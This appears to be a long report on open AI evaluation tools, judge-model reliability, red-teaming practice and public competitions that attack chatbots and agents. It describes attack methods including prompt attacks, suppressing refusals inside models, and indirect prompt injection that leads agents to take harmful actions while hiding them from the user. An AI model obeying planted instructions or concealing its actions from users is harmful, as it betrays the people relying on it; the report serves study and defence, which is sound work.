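A single Petri audit can produce hundreds of transcripts, each of which can run to tens of thousands of words. People are unlikely to read them all, so the results depend heavily on the judge model.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, different judges gave different scores, and the same judge's scores sometimes changed when it scored the same transcripts twice. The correlation between a judge's two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards three of OpenAI's models, including itself. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. Judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against their instructions, because of something else in it.

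Anthropic told the judge to pick out relevant quotations before writing its verdict, after which its verdicts contained far fewer invented details. It also added categories such as "disappointing behaviour", so that a judge could flag something odd without calling it misaligned. To limit favouritism, it averaged the scores of all five judges.

Averaging the judges' scores helps if the judges make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because developers train their models on much of the same text. Anthropic therefore recommends that researchers read a representative sample of transcripts and compare their own scores with the judge's. This is slower, and people also disagree about what counts as misaligned, but without it a researcher can't know whether the judge's scores measure what she thinks they measure.

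### Can other people reproduce the results?

Supporters of open tools often say that these tools make results reproducible. This is plausible for a test like the one about the boots, because anyone can obtain the questions, the solver and the scorer, and can also keep a copy of the model if it is open-weight.

Petri is harder to reproduce. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor improvises the scenario differently each time, so two runs from the same seed are not easy to compare. The auditor and the judge are also often closed models. If their providers retire them, nobody can repeat the audit exactly, even if the target is an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine.

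People often fail to publish what others would need to repeat even a simple test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each result came with a few basic settings. These included temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer, which matters because a model that runs out of space may never reach its conclusion. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for the test's plan and limits, among other things.

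They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these settings. The plan and limits were missing from every test of multi-step tasks. In the 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

Results from different testers could also rarely be compared, because only one party had reported on 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The rate of disagreement among the rest depends on the method of counting. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, but in 94 of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

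A benchmark's name can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The score was actually for MATH-500, a smaller selection of those problems, so a reader who compared it with another model's score on the full set would be comparing two different tests.

The open tools may have done their job despite these findings. Inspect records the settings automatically, so many of the missing details may be in private logs. Testers don't have to publish their logs, and they may have a good reason not to, since the logs contain the test questions and publishing those could contaminate later models. But that doesn't justify leaving out the temperature. Reuel and colleagues have built a public website that shows which details are missing from each result. They chose not to grade anyone, so the site will only help if the gaps embarrass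 developers or their customers start asking about them.

Open tools therefore make it much easier to produce a repeatable test, but the claim that they make published results reproducible is too strong.

### Two changes of control in 2026

Anyone can use an open testing tool, but the person or organisation in charge of it decides which bugs to fix, which models to support and which tests to run by default. In 2026, control of two such tools, Promptfoo and Petri, changed hands or began to.

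On March 9, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that it would continue to support many providers' models, and that OpenAI would give them more resources.

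The worry is that OpenAI would control a tool that people use to compare its models with its competitors'. Rigging the scoring would be risky, because a programmer could read the code and notice. Testing software is much easier to check in this way than a model's weights. But if the tool took months to support a competitor's new model, or never got a test for a weakness in OpenAI's products, outsiders could not easily tell whether this was deliberate.

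Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* on May 8 that Anthropic had transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral and credible. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, since Anthropic is no longer in charge of a test that its own models have to take. But many of the scenarios and scoring categories came from Anthropic, and others will need time to replace or add to them.

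Testers also depend on Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish open-weight models and datasets. Several of the UK AI Security Institute's examples for Inspect load their questions directly from the site. If a dataset disappeared from it, a test that uses that dataset could stop working even if Inspect hadn't changed.

A change of control at such a site could matter more than one at a testing tool, because the site would be difficult to replace. Users who dislike what happens to Promptfoo can copy its code and leave, which isn't possible with a website that stores other people's models and serves them worldwide.

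### What an open licence guarantees

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) has an MIT licence, and SourceForge, a software directory, lists the same licence for Petri. The licence allows anyone to use, copy, change and redistribute the software, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. A new owner can release future versions under different terms, but people who have the old version can keep using it and develop it independently, which is called a fork.

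The ability to fork a tool is a valuable protection for users, and it may also discourage bad behaviour by an owner who knows they can leave. But a fork needs people to maintain it. Providers change their services and release new models, so a testing tool that nobody updates gradually stops being useful.

Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a repository of dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, contributed by the community. The UK institute created the repository with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. Others can report a fault and upload a log that demonstrates it. The licence lets anyone change their own copy, but the maintainers don't have to accept the correction, and most users will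 run the official version.

A licence also doesn't cover default settings, which matter because many people never change them. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a standard audit uses more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring categories, and the filter for unrealistic messages is off unless the user turns it on. Whoever chooses these defaults strongly influences what testers find. Meridian Labs also warns that a full audit takes a few hours and incurs significant fees from model providers, which may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. Although the software is free, testers may not get far with it if they can't afford the fees or a provider blocks them.

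### The case for public funding

Tool maintainers need funding, and an AI company is an awkward source for a tool that tests its products. Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI needs public funding and public institutions. They want governments, universities, non-profits and other publicly accountable bodies to host and maintain models and the infrastructure around them. They worry that volunteers who contribute tests and tools think they are building something shared, while much of the benefit goes to large companies with closed models.

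Their argument is mainly about models, which need enormous computing power. The argument is easier to make for testing tools, which cost far less. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a project page on a charitable funding site, mentions an expected £53,000 for three months of work through a contract with the UK institute. The maintainers say that research code is notoriously low quality and that tests are complicated to keep running. Maintenance is unglamorous and benefits everyone a little, so there is a good chance that nobody will do enough of it without a grant.

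Public money has drawbacks too. A government may care more about cyberattacks and weapons than about whether a chatbot gives bad benefits advice in Welsh, and it can cut funding after an election. Governments also buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to do well. Funding from several governments and charities would make a tool less dependent on any one of them.

A public replacement for Hugging Face's hosting would cost much more than a few programmers' salaries, but testers don't need everything on the site. A university or national library could keep copies of the most widely used test datasets, where their licences allow it, for a small fraction of the cost.

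## Red teaming as a shared method: definitions, scoring and judgment

Red teaming has no fixed list of questions, so a team that wants to repeat an exercise needs to know what the original testers were looking for, how long they tried and what they counted as success. Published accounts often leave some of this out.

### From war games to chatbots

People have long appointed someone to argue for the other side. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Devil's Advocate, a role the Catholic Church introduced in the thirteenth century to question the case for making someone a saint. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was already using the name "red team" in the 1960s. A "blue team" represented the United States.

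Red teams in this tradition examine plans and organisations as well as technology. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI developers have kept only part of this tradition. Most red teaming of generative AI consists of sending prompts and reading the answers. But routine practices inside an organisation can also cause disasters, as researchers concluded about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A red team in the older sense might ask whether anyone at a company has the authority to delay a release.

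Early red teaming of chatbots relied on people. For the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset, crowdworkers held about 5,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke three small models into saying offensive things. In 2022, Perez and colleagues instead used one language model to attack another. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), this approach built on the earlier dataset and uncovered several kinds of harm, such as the chatbot discussing some groups of people offensively and leaking private training data.

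A model can write attacks much faster than a person can, but software must then also identify which ones succeeded. Feffer and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on Bot Adversarial Dialogue cover only certain types of offensive reply, so an automated red team that relies on them will miss the other types.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics, wrote a short plan before each attack and then chatted with a model, usually for no more than four exchanges. After each prompt they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

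Showing two answers gave the workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one. It also produced many pairs in which a person had marked one answer as more harmful. The researchers used these pairs to train a preference model, which scores how harmless an answer is.

The workers attacked four kinds of model without knowing which was which:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless;
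- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights so that the answers get higher scores from the preference model.

Each kind of model was tested with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while size made little difference to the others. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though they tended to stay harmless by evading the question. Prompting a model to be harmless did not significantly help, although the same group's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that it did. This is a good argument for red teaming, since people who could adapt their attacks exposed a weakness that a fixed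 test had missed.

These findings rest on scores from the preference model, which the researchers had also used to build the two best-protected kinds of model. A model trained to get high scores from a preference model will tend to get them even where the preference model is wrong. The workers' own ratings are a useful check because the workers didn't know which kind of model they had attacked.

Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks. The nearest public equivalent was much smaller. Ganguli and colleagues knew of no other public set of attacks on a model trained to be safe with human feedback. Other researchers could look for patterns in the successful attacks, train classifiers on them or use them to build automated attackers. They could also read the conversations and disagree with the ratings, which they can't do when a company publishes only a summary.

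However, about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. The main results held up when the researchers allowed for this, but the attacks still may not be typical of what other people would try. None of the 115 workers who completed a survey was under 25. Nearly half of the attacks were on the largest of the models prompted to be harmless, because the researchers needed these conversations to train the preference model.

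### Different exercises under the same name

Feffer and colleagues compared public accounts of six red-teaming exercises. Five tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and the sixth tested several companies' models at the DEF CON hacking conference.

The exercises had little in common. Some organisers looked for a specific threat, such as a risk to national security, while most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some held a single round, and others used the results of early rounds to decide what to test next. Crowds of testers had limited time and could only send prompts and read answers. Experts usually had fewer limits, and some got versions of the model without its safeguards.

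Reporting varied just as much. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and a full set of attacks only for Anthropic's crowdworker study. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

A customer who hears that a company has "red-teamed" its model learns very little. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. They acknowledge that six public accounts cannot show everything companies do and that internal testing may be better than it looks, but outsiders can't give a company credit for work it hasn't described.

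### What a red-teaming report should contain

As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose a long list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The table condenses the list to eight items that another team would need to repeat the exercise or compare results.

The last column shows how far official guidance on a related activity covers the same points. The guidance is *Best Practice*, a document for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and explicitly excludes red teaming, but much of its advice on keeping records applies to both.

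| What to report | Why another team needs it | The network's advice for automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target, version and active safeguards | A newer version or an extra filter can change the result | Record all of these |
| Threat | Testers playing a bored teenager and a hostile government try different things | State the purpose and what the test measures |
| Access | Testers with the weights can find flaws that others can't | Record the provider; nothing on levels of access |
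| Time and attempts | More attempts usually bring more successes | Record the number of trials |
| Instructions | Testers look where organisers point them | Record prompts given to models; nothing on instructions to people |
| Scoring rule | Two teams may score the same answer differently | Record the criteria and check judge models against people |
| Results | A few striking examples don't show how often attacks failed | Keep full logs and report the uncertainty |
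| Fixes | A later team needs to know which flaws should be gone | Nothing |

Most of the gaps in the last column are understandable, since a mathematics test has no attacker and reveals nothing that needs fixing. In other ways, the guidance is stricter than common practice in red teaming. For instance, evaluators should refine their prompts on one part of the data and report results only on another. A red team that refines an attack on 50 harmful requests and then reports its success on the same 50 will probably overstate how well the attack works. However, the network does not ask evaluators to publish their logs, only to keep them.

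Some red teamers may object to any checklist. Singh and colleagues observe that military red teams work outside an organisation's standard procedures, and that standardising them would make them worse at exposing its mistakes. This is a good reason not to prescribe which attacks testers should try, but it doesn't justify omitting the ones they did try, since testers can keep a record without following a set procedure.

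### Attack success rates

Red teamers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%.

A rate of 2% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Each attempt then has a 98% chance of failing. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

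1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87%. With ten attempts it would be about 18%.

Two teams could test the same model and publish very different numbers. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of success. A team that tries each request once would report a rate of about 2%, while a team that tries each request 100 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works would report about 87%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more relevant to a user who might get a harmful answer by accident, and the higher one to an attacker who can keep trying and will recognise a success.

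The formula can't reliably convert one team's figure into the other's, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a team has 50 requests, and the model always grants one and always refuses the other 49. The success rate per attempt is again 2%, but trying each request 100 times would still succeed on only one of the 50.

A tester's attempts also influence each other. Singh and colleagues describe how testers often learn from the model's answers and adapt their prompts, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Feffer and colleagues found that some people with limited time kept returning to an area where harmful answers were easy to get, so 100 successes might be the same flaw found 100 times. Testers also differ in skill, so 100 attempts by one expert are not equivalent to single attempts by 100 beginners.

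Two red teams' success rates are comparable only if both teams defined success the same way and allowed the same number of attempts at similar requests. Preferably, they also allowed the same amount of time and used similar testers.

### What counts as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that many do not explain what they mean by the term. Sixty-six of the papers reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model that scored the answers.

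To see how much this matters, they applied eight automated scoring methods to the same answers. They put 520 harmful requests to two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two kinds of attack. One changes the prompt, and the other interferes with the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. One of the researchers also scored all 1,040 answers to the prompt attack by hand.

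The researcher judged that the prompt attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The automated methods gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. All eight methods agreed on 928 of the answers, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had counted as successes.

Some of these answers are hard for anyone to classify. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two methods flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as a parody.

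Which model appeared safer depended on the scoring tool. One classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, though this difference may be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The researcher's own scores showed little difference between the models.

The threshold for success can also affect the measured success rate. One judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

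Flagging a refusal is an error, but other disagreements reflect a choice about what counts as success. A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with useless ones has complied, but it hasn't helped anyone make a bomb. For the hand scoring, Wan and colleagues counted an answer about weapons or hacking as a success if it supplied steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm. Another team could reasonably choose a different rule, as long as it says so.

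One person assigned the hand scores, so they are a point of reference rather than the truth. The choice of scoring method matters much less when the difference is large. Under all eight methods, suppressing refusals inside the model worked better than changing the prompt, by 58 to 91 percentage points. If two models' rates differ by three points, a buyer choosing between them has much more reason to ask how the testers scored the answers and whether another method would give the same ranking.

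### How instructions change what testers find

Organisers also influence the results by what they tell testers to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, looked at 228 earlier exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then ran an experiment with real instructions from five organisations, including those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022.

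A language model rewrote each set of instructions to target harm to a person's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the harm itself, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one named a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same model then acted as the tester and wrote 100 attacks for each set, which the researchers tried on five open-weight models. They discarded faulty responses, and a judge model scored the remaining 20,812.

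More specific instructions lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest rate, 22.7%, and the middle level the lowest, 16.0%. Instructions with examples of harm had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may trigger refusals.

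The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence about those is stronger than the evidence about examples and definitions. Examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, and other differences between those sets might explain the results. The testers were also language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

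Most of the differences in success rate between kinds of harm are a few percentage points, but so are many differences between models. The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. A success rate may therefore depend nearly as much on what the organisers asked for as on the model they tested.

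A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better instructions. If testers may pursue any physical harm, they can settle for one the model is less well guarded against, which raises the rate but leaves the most dangerous possibility untested. On GLM-5.2, one of the five models, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to 5.3% with the most specific. An organiser who wanted as many successes as possible would choose the broad instructions, but one worried about poison would need the specific ones, even if nearly every attempt failed.

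### Who decides what is harmful

In 2022, Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide which answer was worse without defining "harmful" for them. Anyone who trains a classifier on those choices adopts the judgment of a few dozen prolific American workers, probably without knowing much about them.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. The ten who reused datasets generally adopted their categories of harm too, and people rarely challenged these categories once a dataset had established them. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from another field.

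Those who did make their own choices often relied on personal judgment. One favoured prompts about illegal activity over those about fake celebrity news because he considered illegal activity more serious. Another compiled a list of social stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

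Reusing a dataset lets researchers compare their results fairly with earlier ones. But they also adopt its definition of harm, including whatever that definition omits. A team can get some of the comparability and some broader coverage by reporting results on a standard dataset and adding its own prompts for harms that the dataset leaves out.

Better measurement won't settle every disagreement about how a model should behave. Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google had been adding terms to users' requests so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives would not show only white men. People disagreed about whether a model should avoid repeating historical bias or reproduce history as it was. A red team can show what Gemini drew, but not which aim Google should have preferred.

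Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They want the public to have more say in such questions, and object that public events let people test finished systems but not influence how companies build them. Wider participation would bring in more views but wouldn't make people agree, so organisers would still have to choose a definition. If they published it with the models' answers, others could score those answers by their own standards.

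Some judgments also require knowledge of the subject. One dataset builder told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Wan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own scoring. A person who can tell whether code would work may still accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Likewise, a chemist can judge the poison gas instructions but may be no better than anyone else at recognising an insult in Korean.

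### The effects on testers

A red teamer may have to imagine what a harasser or a sex trafficker would ask, write the prompt and then read the answer. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with moderating social media, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. They add that red teamers deliberately provoke the material themselves, unlike moderators, who remove what other people have written. This may cause guilt or moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own moral code.

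There is little research on how often red teaming distresses the people who do it, and some of the evidence is encouraging. In 2022, Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about the material and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Ganguli and colleagues reported that the workers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. But these workers could stop whenever they liked, which may not be true of an employee who does the same work every day. Gillespie and colleagues are also wary of organisers who call an event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may be too embarrassed to ask for help.

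Testers should be allowed to avoid upsetting topics, but some of the worst harms may then get little attention. Organisers can compensate by recruiting people with relevant experience for those topics, or at least report which topics testers tended to avoid.

Pay also affects who takes part in red teaming. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which it calculated was at least California's minimum wage. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies sometimes reward outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their services instead of money. Red teams will lack people who can't afford to work on those terms, and will miss the problems those people would have noticed.

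Automation can spare people some of this work, but somebody still has to check the results. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed the output of their automated attackers, they had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Human experts, crowds and language models find different flaws, so the choice of testers partly determines the result.

| Testers | Good at | Likely to miss |
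|---|---|---|
| Experts | Difficult attacks, and judging whether a dangerous answer would work | Harms outside their field |
| Crowds | Trying many everyday approaches | Flaws that take time or special knowledge to find |
| Automated attackers | Making thousands of attempts and repeating them cheaply | Harms that nobody specified or that the scoring software doesn't recognise |

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time focused on risks where attacks easily succeeded, so harder ones might go untested. Experts explored their chosen risks in more detail, but which risks they chose depended on who was on the team.

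Automated attackers have often been limited to single prompts. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single-turn attacks. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply during a longer conversation, and newer tools such as Petri can hold such conversations.

The methods complement each other. A crowdworker might notice that a chatbot gives strange advice about medicines, and a pharmacist could then judge which answers are dangerous. After the developer tries to fix the problem, software can test the fix with hundreds of variations of the original prompts.

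All of these testers usually behave like attackers, unlike most users. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". A woman with a history of eating disorders who asks a chatbot for diet advice isn't attacking it, but the answer could still hurt her. Gillespie and colleagues note that testers can play her part, but they need to know what she would ask and which answers would be dangerous for her.

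## Public competitions and other public test environments

The case for openness depends on outsiders finding flaws that a company's own testers missed or kept quiet. One way to check whether they do is to look at public test environments, which are competitions, platforms and test sets that let outsiders test models under common rules. Four large competitions since 2023 leave little doubt that outsiders can make models misbehave, but it is less clear whether the developers learned anything new from the results.

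| Competition | Who took part | What they tested | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 conference visitors and invited students | Models from eight developers | Up to 21 set challenges in 50 minutes | 164,208 messages; the organisers' announcement gave no count of flaws |
| DEF CON, 2024 | Conference visitors | One open model, OLMo | Show that the model falls short of its documentation | At least one addition to the documentation |
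| Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people online | 22 models | Cause any of 44 forbidden behaviours | About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan, published in March 2026 | 464 people online | 13 models | Cause harm without the user noticing, in 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts |

### Two years at DEF CON

In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence invited visitors at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas to test language models. Their announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop. The challenges included making a model get a calculation wrong and making it insist that an invented ocean or city was real. Judges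 awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

The organisers wanted to hear from people whom technology companies seldom consult, so they brought in 220 community college students and others from 18 states. This was a sensible response to the complaint that a company's testers look only where they expect trouble. But a participant who tried all 21 challenges had less than two and a half minutes for each. The organisers had also designed the challenges with the companies, the White House and civil-society groups, so someone who knew of a harm that wasn't on the list earned nothing by finding it. Some challenges targeted familiar flaws, such as mistakes in arithmetic, which most developers in 2023 already knew their models made.

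The 2024 event was narrower and more demanding. According to CSET (2024), participants looked for ways a single model failed to behave as its model card described. A model card is a document that describes what a model should do and where it falls short. The model was a version of Ai2's OLMo, with a second Ai2 model as a filter. Because a language model's answers vary, one bad answer was not enough to show a flaw.

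Suppose the card states that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A tester asks 20 such questions and the model answers three, a failure rate of 15%. A model that refuses 95% would still answer three or more out of 20 about 8% of the time by chance. If she asks 200 questions and the model answers 30, the failure rate is the same, but the probability of so many failures by chance is less than one in a million. On the second day, the organisers added a higher prize tier for substantial flaws, and entrants had to collect hundreds of samples to reach it.

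Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. He asked OLMo for help with laws that didn't exist, and it made up their contents. He explains in his account for CSET that the safeguards should have stopped the model from giving legal advice at all. His report led to a new warning in the model card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified professional.

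Of the four competitions, this one provides the clearest example of an outsider's finding that led to a change. The change was modest because a warning doesn't stop a model from inventing laws. The weakness was also already known, and Shea-Blymyer got the idea from a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research. He added evidence about this particular model, which would be useful to a law firm considering it.

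The judges spent the whole weekend checking the evidence in the reports by hand. On the second day, they stopped accepting submissions in other languages because they had trouble grading answers in Japanese or Korean. That was understandable, but it excluded some of the flaws that a company's own testers are most likely to miss.

### Competitions to break AI agents

Later competitions tested agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as sort e-mail or order goods. An agent can cause damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually causes none until somebody acts on it.

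The AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge's 44 scenarios, which used simulated tools. In one, the agent manages the records of 100 fictional patients and is told never to show one patient's record to another, and participants had to get it to break that rule. Software judged the attempts first, and experts at the UK institute reviewed appeals.

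Every model failed at least once on each of the 44 behaviours. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 1.5% on the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering to 6.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not consistently better at resisting attacks. Zou and colleagues later collected 4,700 of the best attacks and found that they also worked on models outside the competition.

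*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, which was smaller and had stricter rules. Participants could attack only by prompt injection, which meant hiding instructions in material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something specific and harmful and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They again broke every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

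The tasks changed too much between the two competitions for the results to show whether models had become safer. A later test, in which Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 successful attacks, hints at progress. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But the collection included attacks developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one, so the comparison favours the newer one.

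### Two success rates for one competition

In the 2025 challenge, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. However, The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average.

The higher number, 12.7%, comes from a table by Zou and colleagues, who call it an average but do not explain how they calculated it. It can't be the share of attempts that succeeded, because Gray Swan published the number of attempts and successes for each of the 22 models, and no model had a rate above 6.5%.

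The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated a success rate for each scenario and then averaged those rates, giving each scenario equal weight. Suppose a competition has two scenarios, and participants succeed in 9 of 900 attempts at the hard one (1%) and 25 of 100 attempts at the easy one (25%). Overall, 34 of 1,000 attempts succeed, or 3.4%, but the average of the two scenarios' rates is 13%.

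Something similar could have happened in the real competition, because some scenarios were much easier than others. The average rate was 27.1% when participants hid instructions in material the agent read and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. The researchers may instead have counted sessions, each of which might include several attempts. Their definition mentions sessions, but the rates they give for individual models are close to Gray Swan's rates per attempt, so this seems less likely.

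If the averaging explanation is right, both numbers are correct, with 3.4% describing the typical attempt and 12.7% the typical scenario. A company would be wrong to treat 12.7% as the chance that the next attack on its agent will succeed. It would also be wrong to treat 3.4% that way, because its agent may be easier or harder to attack than those in the competition.

### What a successful attack shows

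The competitions show that all of the tested models could be broken. Participants had thousands of successes, and one genuine success against each model is enough to establish this.

Public competitions are also good evidence that models differ in how well they resist attacks. In the competition published in 2026, participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the software started each person on a model chosen more or less at random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain why attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. Small differences are less reliable, because the organisers ran each attack only once and many successful attacks failed when they tried them again. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards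 and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent.

The competition's attack success rates are of very little use for estimating how often agents fail in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The organisers also asked companies to turn off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack. This is reasonable for the average attacker, but a criminal with more time and money than the participants might do better. The researchers add that even a low rate matters when an agent handles thousands of messages a day.

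The results also don't show whether the developers already knew about these flaws, and the case for openness depends on this. Developers certainly knew that planted instructions could mislead agents, because researchers had been publishing on the problem for years, but they may not have known about the particular attacks. In 2025 the sponsoring companies received all the attack data. In the later competition they received the data on their own models, and the organisers published only 95 attacks. Companies probably wouldn't pay for this data if they already knew everything in it.

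Organisers could better measure how much outsiders add by asking each company for a sealed list of known weaknesses before a competition starts, then comparing it with what participants find. This would take fairly little effort, but companies might refuse because the comparison would also show which flaws they had known about and left in place.

### Prizes, participants and sponsors

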